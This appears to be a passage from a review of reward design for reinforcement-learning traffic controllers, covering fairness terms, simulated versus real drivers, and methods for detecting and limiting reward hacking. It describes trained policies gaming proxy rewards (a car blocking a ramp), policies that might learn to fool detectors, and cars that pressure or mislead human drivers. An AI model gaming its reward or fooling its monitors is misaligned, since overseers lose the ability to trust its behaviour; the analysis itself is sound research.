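In Wang and colleagues' system, the two problems are linked, because only controlled cars within 30 metres of the junction report queues and waits. Suppose six cars fill that stretch and each is controlled with probability p. The chance that none of them is controlled is (1 − p)⁶, which is 5% when p is 40% but 74% when p is 5%. For a queue of two cars, the chances are 36% and 90%. A side road without a controlled car appears empty, however long its drivers have been waiting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system may underestimate queues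 and waits when most vehicles have human drivers. If Islam and Li's controller measures queues the same way, it would underestimate them where the fairness term is most needed.

Wang and colleagues report a benefit from very few controlled cars. At one junction, congestion formed at 200 vehicles per hour without controlled cars, but when they made up 5% of traffic, they prevented it even at 700. However, the study defines congestion as an average speed below 1 m/s. That is a low standard, and a junction can meet it even if cars on one road rarely get through. At three of the four main junctions, controlled cars had to make up roughly 60–70% of traffic to match or beat the average waits under traffic lights. At the fourth, 20% was enough.

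The courteous controller can help side-road traffic considerably even when it controls only a small share of vehicles. It works at a three-way junction where road signs give the main road priority, and its only action is to tell controlled cars on particular routes to stop and let others go. With 10% of vehicles controlled and 1,000–2,000 arriving per hour, the share of side-road vehicles that got through during the simulation rose from 74.3% to 95.6%, and their median travel time fell by 61%.

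This delayed controlled cars on the main road by about 13 seconds on average. They also held up some of the human drivers behind them, but the average travel time of human drivers on the main road hardly changed. The delay is better distributed than in Klimke and colleagues' first attempt, where a whole stream of priority traffic had to stop. But passengers of controlled cars sacrifice some of their time, which raises the same questions of consent as altruistic cars in general.

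This result is more convincing than most because Yan, Welschehold and colleagues count travel time from the moment a vehicle was due to enter, including any time spent queuing beyond the edge of the map. They also include vehicles that never got through in their comparisons of average travel time. In a second test with traffic counts from a junction in Freiburg, Germany, the median travel time stayed about the same and the gains came mainly from the longest trips on the side road.

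But the controller needs the position, speed, route and arrival time of every vehicle within 150 metres, including those with human drivers. That requires roadside sensors or some way for ordinary cars to report their position. The controller's advantage also shrinks in heavy traffic. With 2,000–3,000 vehicles arriving per hour and 10% of them controlled, 74.6% of all vehicles got through, compared with 59.8% under road signs alone and 77.9% under a trained traffic light. A few controlled cars can therefore make a junction fairer if the controller has data on the people it is supposed to help and the junction isn't already overloaded.

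### Fairness between human drivers and automated cars

Fairness can also refer to types of vehicle instead of roads. Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, train a system that sets traffic lights and assigns lanes at a four-way junction with twelve lanes. Its reward includes this fairness cost:

fairness cost = |human drivers' average delay − automated cars' average delay| / the larger of the two

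Cars on a side road could wait indefinitely without affecting this cost, as long as human drivers and automated cars there waited equally long. Conversely, Islam and Li's queue penalty would not penalize a controller for making human drivers wait longer than automated cars on every road.

Under the new system, human drivers' delays were 1.59 times those of automated cars. That ratio was 11.2% higher than under the earlier learned controller in Sekar and Nezamoddini's comparison, though they present it as an improvement. Delays fell for both groups, by 6.9% for human drivers and 15.9% for automated cars. The new system is less fair by an egalitarian standard because the gap widened, but preferable by a Rawlsian one because the worse-off group waits less than before.

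These figures need some caution because Sekar and Nezamoddini also report that the average delay over all vehicles fell by 51.7% against the same controller, which is hard to reconcile with reductions of 7% and 16% in the two groups. They take fairness costs below 1 as a sign of good performance for both groups, but their formula can't give a cost above 1. A ratio of 1.59 gives a cost of only 0.37. The delay cost in the same reward is typically between 7 and 12, so the fairness term probably had little influence on what the system learned.

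### Getting merging cars off the ramp

At a merge, the unfairness often takes the form of a car stuck at the end of the acceleration lane, the strip where drivers from a ramp get up to speed. Ibork, Won and Das (2026), in *Z-Merge*, penalise controlled cars for staying there:

deadlock penalty = −exp(−(x − L)² / (10 × L))

Here x is how far the car has travelled along the lane and L is the length of the lane, both in metres. On a 100-metre lane, the penalty is 0.08 when the car is 50 metres from the end, 0.41 at 30 metres, 0.90 at 10 metres and 1 at the end. A stopped car receives the penalty ten times a second, so the total grows as it waits. This gives the car a reason to merge while it still has room to choose a gap.

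The shape is the reverse of Klimke and colleagues' penalty, which increases with distance from the stop line because cars at their crossroads were stopping too early. On an acceleration lane, the problem is that cars merge too late.

The reward also has a term for queues on the main road before the merge and on the acceleration lane:

queue penalty = −log₁₀(cars queuing on the main road + cars queuing on the acceleration lane)

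This penalty counts a queuing car equally on either road, but each additional car adds less. Going from one car to ten adds 1, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.3. Ibork and colleagues then pass every term through tanh, the flattening function from the route-choice rewards, so the controller gains little reward by stopping a bad queue from getting worse.

Ibork and colleagues tested the controller in dense traffic, with 3,600 vehicles per hour in each main-road lane and 900 on the ramp. They count a merge as successful if the vehicle joins the main road without a collision and without stopping at the end of the acceleration lane.

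| Share of controlled vehicles | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful merges | 16.5% | 25.3% | 51.2% | 85.2% | 93.3% |
| Controlled cars that collide | 6.3% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 2.7% |

With 5% of vehicles controlled, five out of six ramp vehicles still failed to merge properly, and two simpler controllers did about as well. The deadlock penalty can only change how a controlled car on the acceleration lane behaves. A human driver stuck there depends on a controlled car on the main road to open a gap, and at 5% there is rarely one nearby. The results are much better at 60%, but Ibork and colleagues did not train a version without the deadlock penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. The success rate also doesn't measure how long the remaining 7% were stuck.

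Neither penalty covers the ramp before the acceleration lane. A controlled car that stopped there would avoid the deadlock penalty, and the drivers queuing behind it would not add to the queue penalty.

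## Do real drivers respond as the simulated ones do?

Simulated drivers follow the car ahead fairly realistically, but real drivers also cut in, overtake, lose patience and learn what to expect from a car that keeps giving way. The policy is trained to maximise its reward among simulated drivers, so errors in how they behave carry over into what it learns. For example, if no simulated driver moves into a large gap, training does not discourage the policy from leaving one.

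### What the standard model leaves out

The IDM calculates how hard a driver accelerates or brakes and nothing else. Simulators such as SUMO add a separate rule for changing lanes, but many of the policies in earlier sections trained on a single lane, where that rule never applies. Four omissions matter most for the value of a trained policy:

| Missing behaviour | What happens to a policy trained without it |
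|---|---|
| Cutting into a large gap | The gap absorbs less of a wave than it did in training, and reopening it delays everyone behind |
| Overtaking a slow car | Fewer drivers stay behind to benefit from the smooth driving, and those who leave may start waves in the next lane |
| Impatience | Holding people back looks safe in simulation, but someone who has waited a long time may take a risk to get ahead |
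| Learning that controlled cars yield | Giving way works as planned at first, then drivers start to count on it and the car has to yield more often |

A large gap illustrates the first of these. Suppose traffic ahead of a controlled car alternates between 20 seconds at 12 m/s and 20 seconds at 8 m/s. To hold a steady 10 m/s, the controlled car needs a gap that can grow and shrink by 40 metres, say between 10 and 50 metres. Just as the gap reaches 50 metres, a driver from the next lane moves a 5-metre car into the middle of it. That leaves 22.5 metres, and the traffic ahead now slows to 8 m/s:

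gap after t seconds = 22.5 − 2t

The gap shrinks to 10 metres after about 6 seconds. The controlled car then has to brake to 8 m/s for the remaining 14 seconds, so the wave still reaches the drivers behind it. To restore its buffer, the car must drop back another 27.5 metres, which takes 2.75 seconds at 10 m/s. With one cut-in a minute, the car loses about 45 seconds over ten kilometres, as does every driver who stays behind it. A single-lane simulation doesn't include this braking or delay.

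In the CIRCLES simulations, most of the fuel saving in heavy waves remained even when drivers could change lanes and cut in. Overtaking could matter more for a controller that saves fuel by driving slowly, like the one that held free-flowing traffic to about 50 mph. Its simulated saving depended on everyone staying behind it, and on a real highway many drivers would pass.

### Policies tested in unfamiliar traffic

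FollowerStopper, the hand-written rule from the ring-road experiment, did worse when drivers could change lanes. Researchers at the University of Western Australia reproduced the experiment in simulation, then added a second lane. According to Traffic Technology Today, simulated drivers cut in front of the controlled cars more often because of the larger gaps, and lead author Liam Cummins said this "triggers stop-and-go waves themselves".

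Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, trained policies on single-lane rings, then tested them without further training on a simulated mile of Interstate 210, where they controlled 5% of vehicles. The policies left gaps too small to absorb the waves coming from further ahead, and traffic kept stopping and starting.

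The remedy was to add and remove cars at random during training. Each new car entered halfway along a gap at the average speed, which is how a cut-in looks to the driver behind. Policies trained this way removed most of the waves on the simulated highway. The cut-ins didn't have to be very realistic, but their frequency mattered. When training had four times as many cut-ins as the target road, the controlled cars left needlessly large gaps even in light traffic, and average speed and throughput fell.

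Kreidieh and colleagues scored the policies on the highway by how long drivers were stopped, and the overcautious policy did well on that measure. A designer who looked only at stopped time could have chosen a policy that slowed everyone down. Their reward has a similar gap, because it covers only the controlled car's speed and acceleration and leaves out the drivers behind.

More encouraging evidence comes from Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*. They used a highway merge and a reward that builds on the work of Cui and colleagues:

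reward per step on the road = −η + (1 − η) × average speed / maximum speed

Here η is a weight between 0 and 1. As in Cui and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for each step and a bonus for leaving discourage cars from blocking the road.

The researchers trained 30 policies, one for each combination of three traffic levels, five percentages of controlled cars and two ways of placing those cars (evenly or at random). They then tested each policy in conditions it had not trained in. The best one had trained in the heaviest traffic, with 30% of vehicles controlled and placed at random. It beat human-only traffic even when only 1% of vehicles were controlled. That result was statistically significant over 100 simulations, though the gain may have been small.

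Training with randomly placed cars also produced policies that worked better when cars were evenly spaced, probably because the training covered a wider variety of situations. But a policy trained in light traffic did worse as traffic got heavier.

Zhang and colleagues chose the best policy by its results on the single-ramp road, so the tests on other roads are better evidence that it is robust. With two ramps 200 to 800 metres apart, the policy still improved outflow, but by a few per cent at most. On a two-lane main road, where it controlled 10% of the cars in the right-hand lane, it again did better than human-only traffic. Fewer drivers left the right-hand lane because it flowed better, and this also reduced disturbance in the left-hand lane somewhat. Leaving lane changes out of training therefore doesn't always exaggerate how well a policy works.

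Nobody has shown that the policy helps when the controlled cars drive in the left-hand lane, where the researchers placed none. The simulated drivers were also all equally aggressive.

### Training among varied drivers

A designer who doesn't know how people drive can train a policy among many kinds of simulated driver, a technique called domain randomisation. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, tried it with one car that merges from a ramp. Each simulated driver got its own following time, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, and its own top speed, acceleration limits and eagerness to change lanes. A success is a run without a collision:

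| Traffic in the test | Trained among standard drivers | Trained among varied drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard drivers | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Varied drivers | 56.0% | 99.3% |
| Drivers from a more realistic simulator | 95.2% | 98.2% |

The policy trained among standard drivers did very well with them but crashed in 44% of runs when the drivers changed. Training among varied drivers somewhat reduced performance in standard traffic, but the third row is the best guide to a real road because neither policy had trained in that simulator. The two policies differ there by only three percentage points, though the gap widened to about six in denser traffic.

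In the realistic simulator, the policy trained among varied drivers crashed less but earned a lower average reward. Besides collisions, the reward penalises jerky driving, stopping, merging away from the middle of the gap and making the driver behind brake, so the policy must have done worse on some of these. Nearby drivers could therefore be safer but have a less pleasant encounter.

The designer also has to vary the right driver traits. When Lin and colleagues varied everything except top speed in training, success among varied drivers fell to 65%. These simulated drivers differ from one another, but none of them changes its behaviour after meeting the controlled car.

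Researchers are replacing such formulas with models learned from data. Rahmani and colleagues describe several kinds in their 2026 survey, including imitation learning, which trains a network to copy what recorded drivers did in each situation. This captures more of the variety among people than the IDM does. But they find that earlier surveys neglected several requirements, including counterfactual validity, which means that simulated people should react correctly when a controlled car does something that didn't happen in the recording.

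In a replayed recording, the other cars move the same way whatever the controlled car does, so it can't show how drivers would respond. A network trained to imitate people can react, but its reactions are least reliable in situations that are rare in its training data. Recordings from roads with few controlled cars also can't show how people will drive after months of meeting them every day.

### Cars that plan around a driver's reaction

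Besides coping with human drivers' reactions, a controller can choose its actions to cause particular reactions. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) proposed this because cars that treat people as moving obstacles tend to drive too defensively. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives examples of such cars failing to merge or getting stuck at four-way stops.

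The method first needs an estimate of what drivers care about. The researchers get one through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks at how people drive and works out a reward that would make this behaviour the best choice. The car then solves two problems, one inside the other:

driver's reaction to a plan = the actions with the highest driver's reward, given that plan

car's plan = the plan with the highest car's reward, given the driver's reaction to it

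The car takes the first step of its plan, observes what the driver does and plans again. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

Suppose a car wants to move into the next lane, just ahead of a human driver. With invented rewards in seconds of delay and a crash counted as 1,000 seconds for each of them, the calculation looks like this:

| Car's plan | Driver's reward for keeping speed | Driver's reward for braking | Predicted reaction | Car's reward |
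|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a larger gap | 0 | −2 | Keeps speed | −6 |
| Move in now | −1,000 | −2 | Brakes | 0 |

The car moves in because it predicts that the driver will brake. A planner that treated the driver as an obstacle would predict a crash, so the car would wait.

The prediction assumes that the driver is paying attention. If the driver fails to brake with probability p, moving in has an expected reward of −1,000p, which is better than waiting only when p is below 0.6%. Replanning helps because the car can pull back if the driver doesn't slow down in time. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extends the method so that the car estimates a driver's style or attention by probing, for example by inching forward at a junction and watching how the driver responds.

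The calculation also uses the driver's reward only to predict what the driver will do, so the two seconds the driver loses don't count against the car's plan. The car would move in even if doing so saved it one second and delayed the driver by twenty, because the driver would still rather brake than crash. A designer could add the driver's delay to the car's reward, as with social value orientation, but accurate prediction doesn't require it.

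In simulation, the method produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. Sadigh and colleagues report a car that merges in front of a driver to slow them down, one that blocks two lanes to move a driver into a third, and one that backs up slightly at a junction so the other driver goes first.

Real people in a driving simulator responded much as intended. Dragan reports that the car earned a significantly higher reward than one that treated people as obstacles. So such a car can influence drivers, at least in the short term. But a higher reward for the car doesn't show whether the drivers were better off.

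### What happens when drivers learn

The influence can wear off within a single session. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people meet a car of this kind 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at a junction and at a roundabout. The car's reward was the negative of the human driver's speed, minus a penalty for a collision, so its goal was to slow people down.

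Forty-five online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. People in both groups yielded at first, but did so less as the encounters went on. They had practised without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so better driving skills probably don't explain the change. The online participants hardly ever yielded at the roundabout, even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

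The participants risked only points, which may have made them bolder than they would be in a real car. They also gained nothing by yielding, so a car might keep its influence for longer if drivers benefited from yielding to it. Still, a policy that depends on surprising people will become less effective as they get used to it, and a test on drivers who are new to it will overstate how well it works.

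People can also learn to exploit a cautious car. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had people play an online game in which their car and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. The car that started closer had the right of way, but the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision.

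Most of the 18 people in this group discovered they could force the car back, and those who did tended to do it at every opportunity. One described the car as "completely submissive". About 15% never took advantage of it.

With another 37 people, the car retaliated. If a player forced it off the bridge, it honked, and in the next round it blocked the bridge for 18 seconds, so the player could earn at most two cents. Most players who had forced the car off stopped doing so after a few such rounds. The horn may have contributed, because without it players hadn't understood why the car was blocking them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the horn from that of the blocking.

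A traffic-smoothing car faces a less direct version of the same problem. It leaves gaps and gives way at merges because the simulated drivers use that room in a fixed way. If real drivers learn to recognise these cars and aim for their gaps, cut-ins will gradually increase, and a week-long test may miss most of the change. Retaliation would be much harder on a highway than on the bridge, where the car met the same player 20 times in a row. It would also delay everyone behind the driver it was meant to punish.

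### Using impatience to increase road capacity

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) applies Sadigh and colleagues' method to a whole road. Controlled cars can follow one another closely, so a road holds more vehicles when they drive in a row than when human drivers separate them. The paper proposes forming these rows by having a controlled car slow down in front of a human driver until the driver becomes impatient and changes lanes. The car's reward can include that lane change as a goal.

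To estimate the gain, Lazar and colleagues assume that cars are 4 metres long, that human drivers leave 30 metres, and that a controlled car leaves 11 metres behind another controlled car and 30 behind a human driver. If a share α of vehicles is controlled, the average road space per vehicle is:

random order: 34 − 19α²

all controlled cars in a row: 34 − 19α

The largest possible gain in capacity is about 20%, when around 60% of vehicles are controlled. The same formulas give a gain of about 5% when 10% of vehicles are controlled, and 3% when 5% are. A small fleet would therefore have to push many people into other lanes for very little extra capacity.

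The simulation had 20 vehicles on two lanes, and the gains mostly fell within the range the theory predicts. But the simulated drivers chose their actions by maximising a reward learned from human driving, and the controlled cars predicted them the same way, so the test could hardly show what happens when the prediction is wrong. A real driver might brake, overtake on the wrong side or follow the slow car for miles. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that differences between people could have a large impact.

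### When does influence become pressure?

All driving influences other drivers. Someone who signals and edges towards the next lane is asking for room, and the driver behind can ease off or carry on. This is ordinary communication as long as the signal is true, the other driver has time to choose, and the car gives up if that driver declines. A car that backs up at a junction also meets these conditions, because it shows the other driver that the way is clear.

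A car that slows down to make a human driver impatient gives the driver no useful information and makes staying in the lane unpleasant until they leave it. Blocking two lanes goes further by removing the choice. Lazar and colleagues write that the car's planning can "manipulate" the human driver's actions.

Honesty alone isn't a sufficient test of a tactic. Crawling in front of another driver works without any deception, because even a driver who knows exactly why the car ahead is slow has to sit behind it or change lanes. One policy trained on a two-lane ring instead used false turn signals, which inconvenience other drivers little but work only while people believe them.

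The proposed remedy for fading influence is harder to defend than either. Sagheb and colleagues suggest making the car less predictable. They tested their approach with people walking across a room in the path of a drone, and the results suggest that unpredictability preserves influence. But one of their three versions deliberately keeps people unsure whether the car is trying to avoid a collision. Drivers on a road need to predict other cars to stay safe, and this version would increase the car's influence by making that harder.

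There is a reasonable argument for assertive cars, since a car that never edges into a gap may never merge, which also delays the people behind it. The National Academies chapter *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the influencing manoeuvres as more efficient and "in many settings safer". That supports taking a turn at a junction or edging into a busy lane, but gives much less support to rearranging traffic by obstructing people who weren't in the car's way.

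The benefit to everyone could still be a reason to do that. Traffic lights also stop people who never agreed to it, for the sake of the traffic as a whole. But a public authority decides where the lights go, they apply to everybody, and drivers can see what they must do. A reserved lane would have the same advantages. Under Lazar and colleagues' assumptions, on a two-lane road where about 69% of vehicles are controlled, a sign reserving one lane for them would raise capacity by 19% over random mixing. That is as much as the best rearrangement could achieve, and no car would have to slow down in front of anyone.

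## How can a bad reward be found and repaired before use?

A designer can find many faults before training by calculating the reward for particular drives. Other faults appear only in the trained policy, which the designer can compare with a policy known to behave acceptably. The designer can also assume that the reward is flawed and limit how far training may move the policy from normal driving, or correct the reward using people's judgements of simulated runs.

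### Checking the reward on paper

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to 19 papers on self-driving cars trained with reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. The checks work for any reward, including one for smoothing traffic, though the cars in these papers were learning only to drive.

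| Check | What the designer looks for | Result in the published rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably two more |
| Preference order | Two drives that people would rank one way and the reward ranks the other way | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked | All 9 tolerated far too many crashes |
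| Learnable loopholes | A bad habit of the trained car that earns reward | One car always stayed in the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the formula omits | No count |
| Redundant terms | The same outcome counted twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Changes to the formula until the trained car behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, time step or end of a run | 9 of 10 papers |

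Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward is flawed. The other four are warning signs.

Shaping terms are risky because they encourage driving habits that usually help but can sometimes do harm. One published reward penalised lane changes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some shaping methods guarantee that the extra terms don't change the best policy. Knox and colleagues found no such guarantee in any of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail.

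They object to trial and error because the designer may fit the reward to one training algorithm and a short training run, then train for much longer with the final version. They accept changes that make the reward measure the desired outcomes better. By that standard, CIRCLES had a good reason to add the fuel used by the drivers behind to its reward, while its penalty on gaps is closer to shaping.

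### What crash rate does a reward allow?

The check on risk tolerance needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a reward gives one point per kilometre and subtracts a penalty for a crash, which ends the trip. A 10-kilometre trip then has these scores:

| Drive | Crash penalty of 3 | Crash penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 10 | 10 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 20 = −15 |

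With a penalty of 3, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked. Hardly anyone would agree with that ranking, so the reward fails the preference-order check, as seven of the nine published rewards did.

A penalty of 20 gives the right order, but it may still allow too many crashes. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose all the others end in a crash halfway. Driving scores the same as staying parked when

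p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−15) = 0

which gives p = 0.6. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point and convert it into a distance:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = (1.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 20 km

Here p / (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, and 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. A car that crashes every 21 kilometres therefore scores higher than a parked one. With one point per kilometre, driving and parking score the same when the distance between crashes, in kilometres, equals the crash penalty, so a designer who wants at least 500,000 kilometres between crashes has to set the penalty at 500,000.

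Under each of the nine published rewards, a car could crash at least 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still score as well as a parked car. The drunk teenagers' crash rate is a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Researchers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. A car crashes often early in training, and if the penalty is too large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. The final reward then still reflects the risk that people would accept.

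The same arithmetic is useful for traffic rewards. Yan and Wu's intersection reward gave one point for each vehicle that left the network and subtracted five for each collision. A policy that caused one more collision but let six more vehicles through would earn a higher reward. That tradeoff may be acceptable in a simulation for studying traffic flow, but not at a real junction.

A designer can also test how a reward scores waiting. In the earlier on-ramp example, two lines of arithmetic showed that a reward based on average speed is higher when a car blocks the ramp, but a designer would only do that arithmetic after thinking of a car that stops there. Paper checks are therefore weakest at catching behaviour that nobody has imagined.

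They need only the reward's score for a drive, so they also work on a formula drafted by a language model. Knox and colleagues recommend them for rewards learned from data, since there is no obvious way to evaluate such a reward fully without already knowing the true one.

### Comparing the policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues tested whether software could detect a harmful policy without access to the true reward. They trained networks of different sizes on faulty rewards. One researcher labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and the team excluded unclear cases. The detector measures how much an unknown policy's behaviour differs from that of a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not ideal.

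In the merge simulation with average speed as the reward, the trusted policy was a network with one hidden layer of four units. Small networks were a sensible choice because they had learned to merge.

The detector lets the unknown policy drive and stops every ten steps to compare two probability distributions. P gives the unknown policy's probability of each action in the current situation, and Q gives the trusted policy's probabilities in the same situation. Pan and colleagues used two measures of the distance between them:

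Hellinger distance = ½ × sum over actions of (√P − √Q)²

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P, M) is the sum over actions of P × ln(P / M). For accelerations, which vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose a car on a ramp can only stop or go. The unknown policy stops 90% of the time and the trusted policy 10% of the time. The Hellinger distance between the two policies is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. If the unknown policy stopped 20% of the time, the Hellinger distance would be 0.01.

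The detector then combines the distances from the whole run into one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The range is more sensitive when a policy drives normally most of the time but does one strange thing. For example, with 26 distances of 0.01 and one of 0.40, the mean is about 0.02 and the range is 0.39.

The table shows how often a detector scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, over all possible pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

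| Simulation and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
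| COVID-19 restrictions, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

For the reward that led to the blocked ramp, the two detectors based on the mean were barely better than guessing. The detector based on the range did better, at 71.4%, but it was the worst of the three when the reward measured speed only near the junction, so a designer with a new reward wouldn't know which detector to trust.

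The samples are also small. Pairing each of the seven problematic policies with each of the 16 acceptable ones gives 112 pairs, and the three detectors ranked 59, 62 and 80 of them correctly. A few more policies could change these figures considerably.

More fundamentally, the distance measures how unusual a policy is, not how harmful it is, and better statistics would not change that. A policy that merges much better than the trusted one also gets a high score. The unknown policy's actions determine which situations arise, so the trusted policy may have to respond to some that were not in its training, where its actions may make little sense.

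Someone still has to look at a policy that a detector flags. Watching one simulated run would probably be enough to spot a blocked ramp, so detectors are more useful when there are too many policies to watch or the harm is harder to see. Pan and colleagues also suggest adding the detector to training, but they warn that the policy might then learn to fool it.

### Limiting how far training can move the policy

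*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking by comparing a trained policy with an ordinary one, which it calls the base policy. It also uses the base policy to prevent hacking. For traffic, the base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.

The definition also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Without that condition, a reward for long commutes would count as a hacked proxy, although nobody would choose it as a measure of good traffic.

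The correlation r is the average, over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, of

[(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true reward − its mean) / its standard deviation]

Average speed passes this test, but the correlation says nothing about behaviour that hardly ever occurs under the base policy, such as stopping on a ramp for good. *Correlated Proxies* proves that the loss from such unfamiliar behaviour has a limit:

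gain in true reward ≥ (1 / r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D))

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations and actions:

D = sum of (trained policy's share − base policy's share)² / base policy's share

Because D divides by the base policy's share, it becomes large when the trained car spends much more time in situations that are rare under the base policy. Suppose human-like cars spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp and the trained car spends 50% of its time there. D is then about 249. If r is 0.5, the proxy would have to rise by nearly 14 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. Moving from an even split between two common situations to 60% and 40% gives a D of only 0.04, and the proxy has to rise by 0.17 standard deviations.

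During training, the designer subtracts a multiple of √D from the proxy reward. In the theory, this multiple is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, so a stronger correlation requires a smaller penalty.

A second network learns to tell whether a situation and action came from the trained policy or the base policy, because nobody can list every possible traffic situation and count how often each occurs. Its output gives an estimate of how much more often the trained policy produces that situation and action than the base policy does, and the training lowers the reward accordingly. Training alternates between the two networks.

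### Why comparing actions is not enough

A penalty that compared only the actions the two policies choose in each situation, as Pan and colleagues' detectors do, would be simpler, but it could miss small differences that add up. Suppose a human-like car gains or loses 0.5 m/s each second with equal probability, while the trained car has a 60% chance of losing 0.5 m/s and a 40% chance of gaining it. The two policies look almost the same at any moment, with a Hellinger distance of 0.005. But the trained car loses 0.1 m/s per second on average, so from 20 m/s it stops in about 200 seconds.

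*Correlated Proxies* proves that for practically any penalty based only on differences in action, there is a case where the proxy minus the penalty goes up and the true reward goes down. A penalty on D avoids this because it increases as the car spends more time in situations rare under the base policy.

The traffic experiment used the same merge simulation and speed reward as before. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, across five training runs. Training on the true reward improves on human-like driving, and the last column shows how much of that improvement each method achieved.

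| Policy | True reward | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on speed, no penalty | −57.38 | None (much worse than human-like driving) |
| Human-like base policy | −2.28 | 0% |
| Trained on speed, best penalty on actions | −1.29 | 73% |
| Trained on speed, best penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | 84% |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | 100% |

Either penalty turned a disastrous reward into a useful one. Including situations helped a little more, but the difference is small given only five runs. Penalizing situations alone was less reliable. One version barely improved on human-like driving, and another had a good median but such a wide spread that at least one run must have performed very badly.

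The evidence for including situations in the penalty is much stronger in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes. Penalties on actions alone did not improve on the base policy, while the best penalty on both situations and actions achieved 86% of the possible improvement.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried penalties of several strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that easily would have less need for a proxy. Calculating the strength instead wouldn't avoid this problem, because the calculation uses r, which depends on the true reward.

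### Training for the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tries to reduce this dependence on one proxy. It considers every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With the proxy rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the training maximises

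r × proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(D − proxy²)

where "proxy" is the trained policy's average proxy reward. At r = 0.9, the second term has about half the weight of the first. At r = 0.3, the value the researchers used for traffic, it has about three times the weight, so the policy has to stay much closer to the base.

They also found a practical flaw in the earlier method. Its second network got too little training to estimate D well, and the policy still reached situations that never occurred under the base policy. Training that network for longer made such situations much rarer.

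Another version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gap ahead, and that only the weights are uncertain. It shows the designer which weights would make the policy look worst, which can help identify the part of the reward that needs attention. But it performed worse when the true reward included a quantity missing from the proxy, which in the traffic case was commute time. This version therefore helps least with the error that led to the blocked ramp.

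### What staying close to human driving can cost

A controller that must stay close to human driving may also miss improvements that human drivers never make. If the controller reaches a situation that never occurs under the base policy, that situation's base share is zero and D becomes infinite, whether the situation is harmful or useful. *Correlated Proxies* proves by example that the formula sometimes can't guarantee a gain for any policy, even when one exists that improves both the proxy and the true reward without reaching any new situations.

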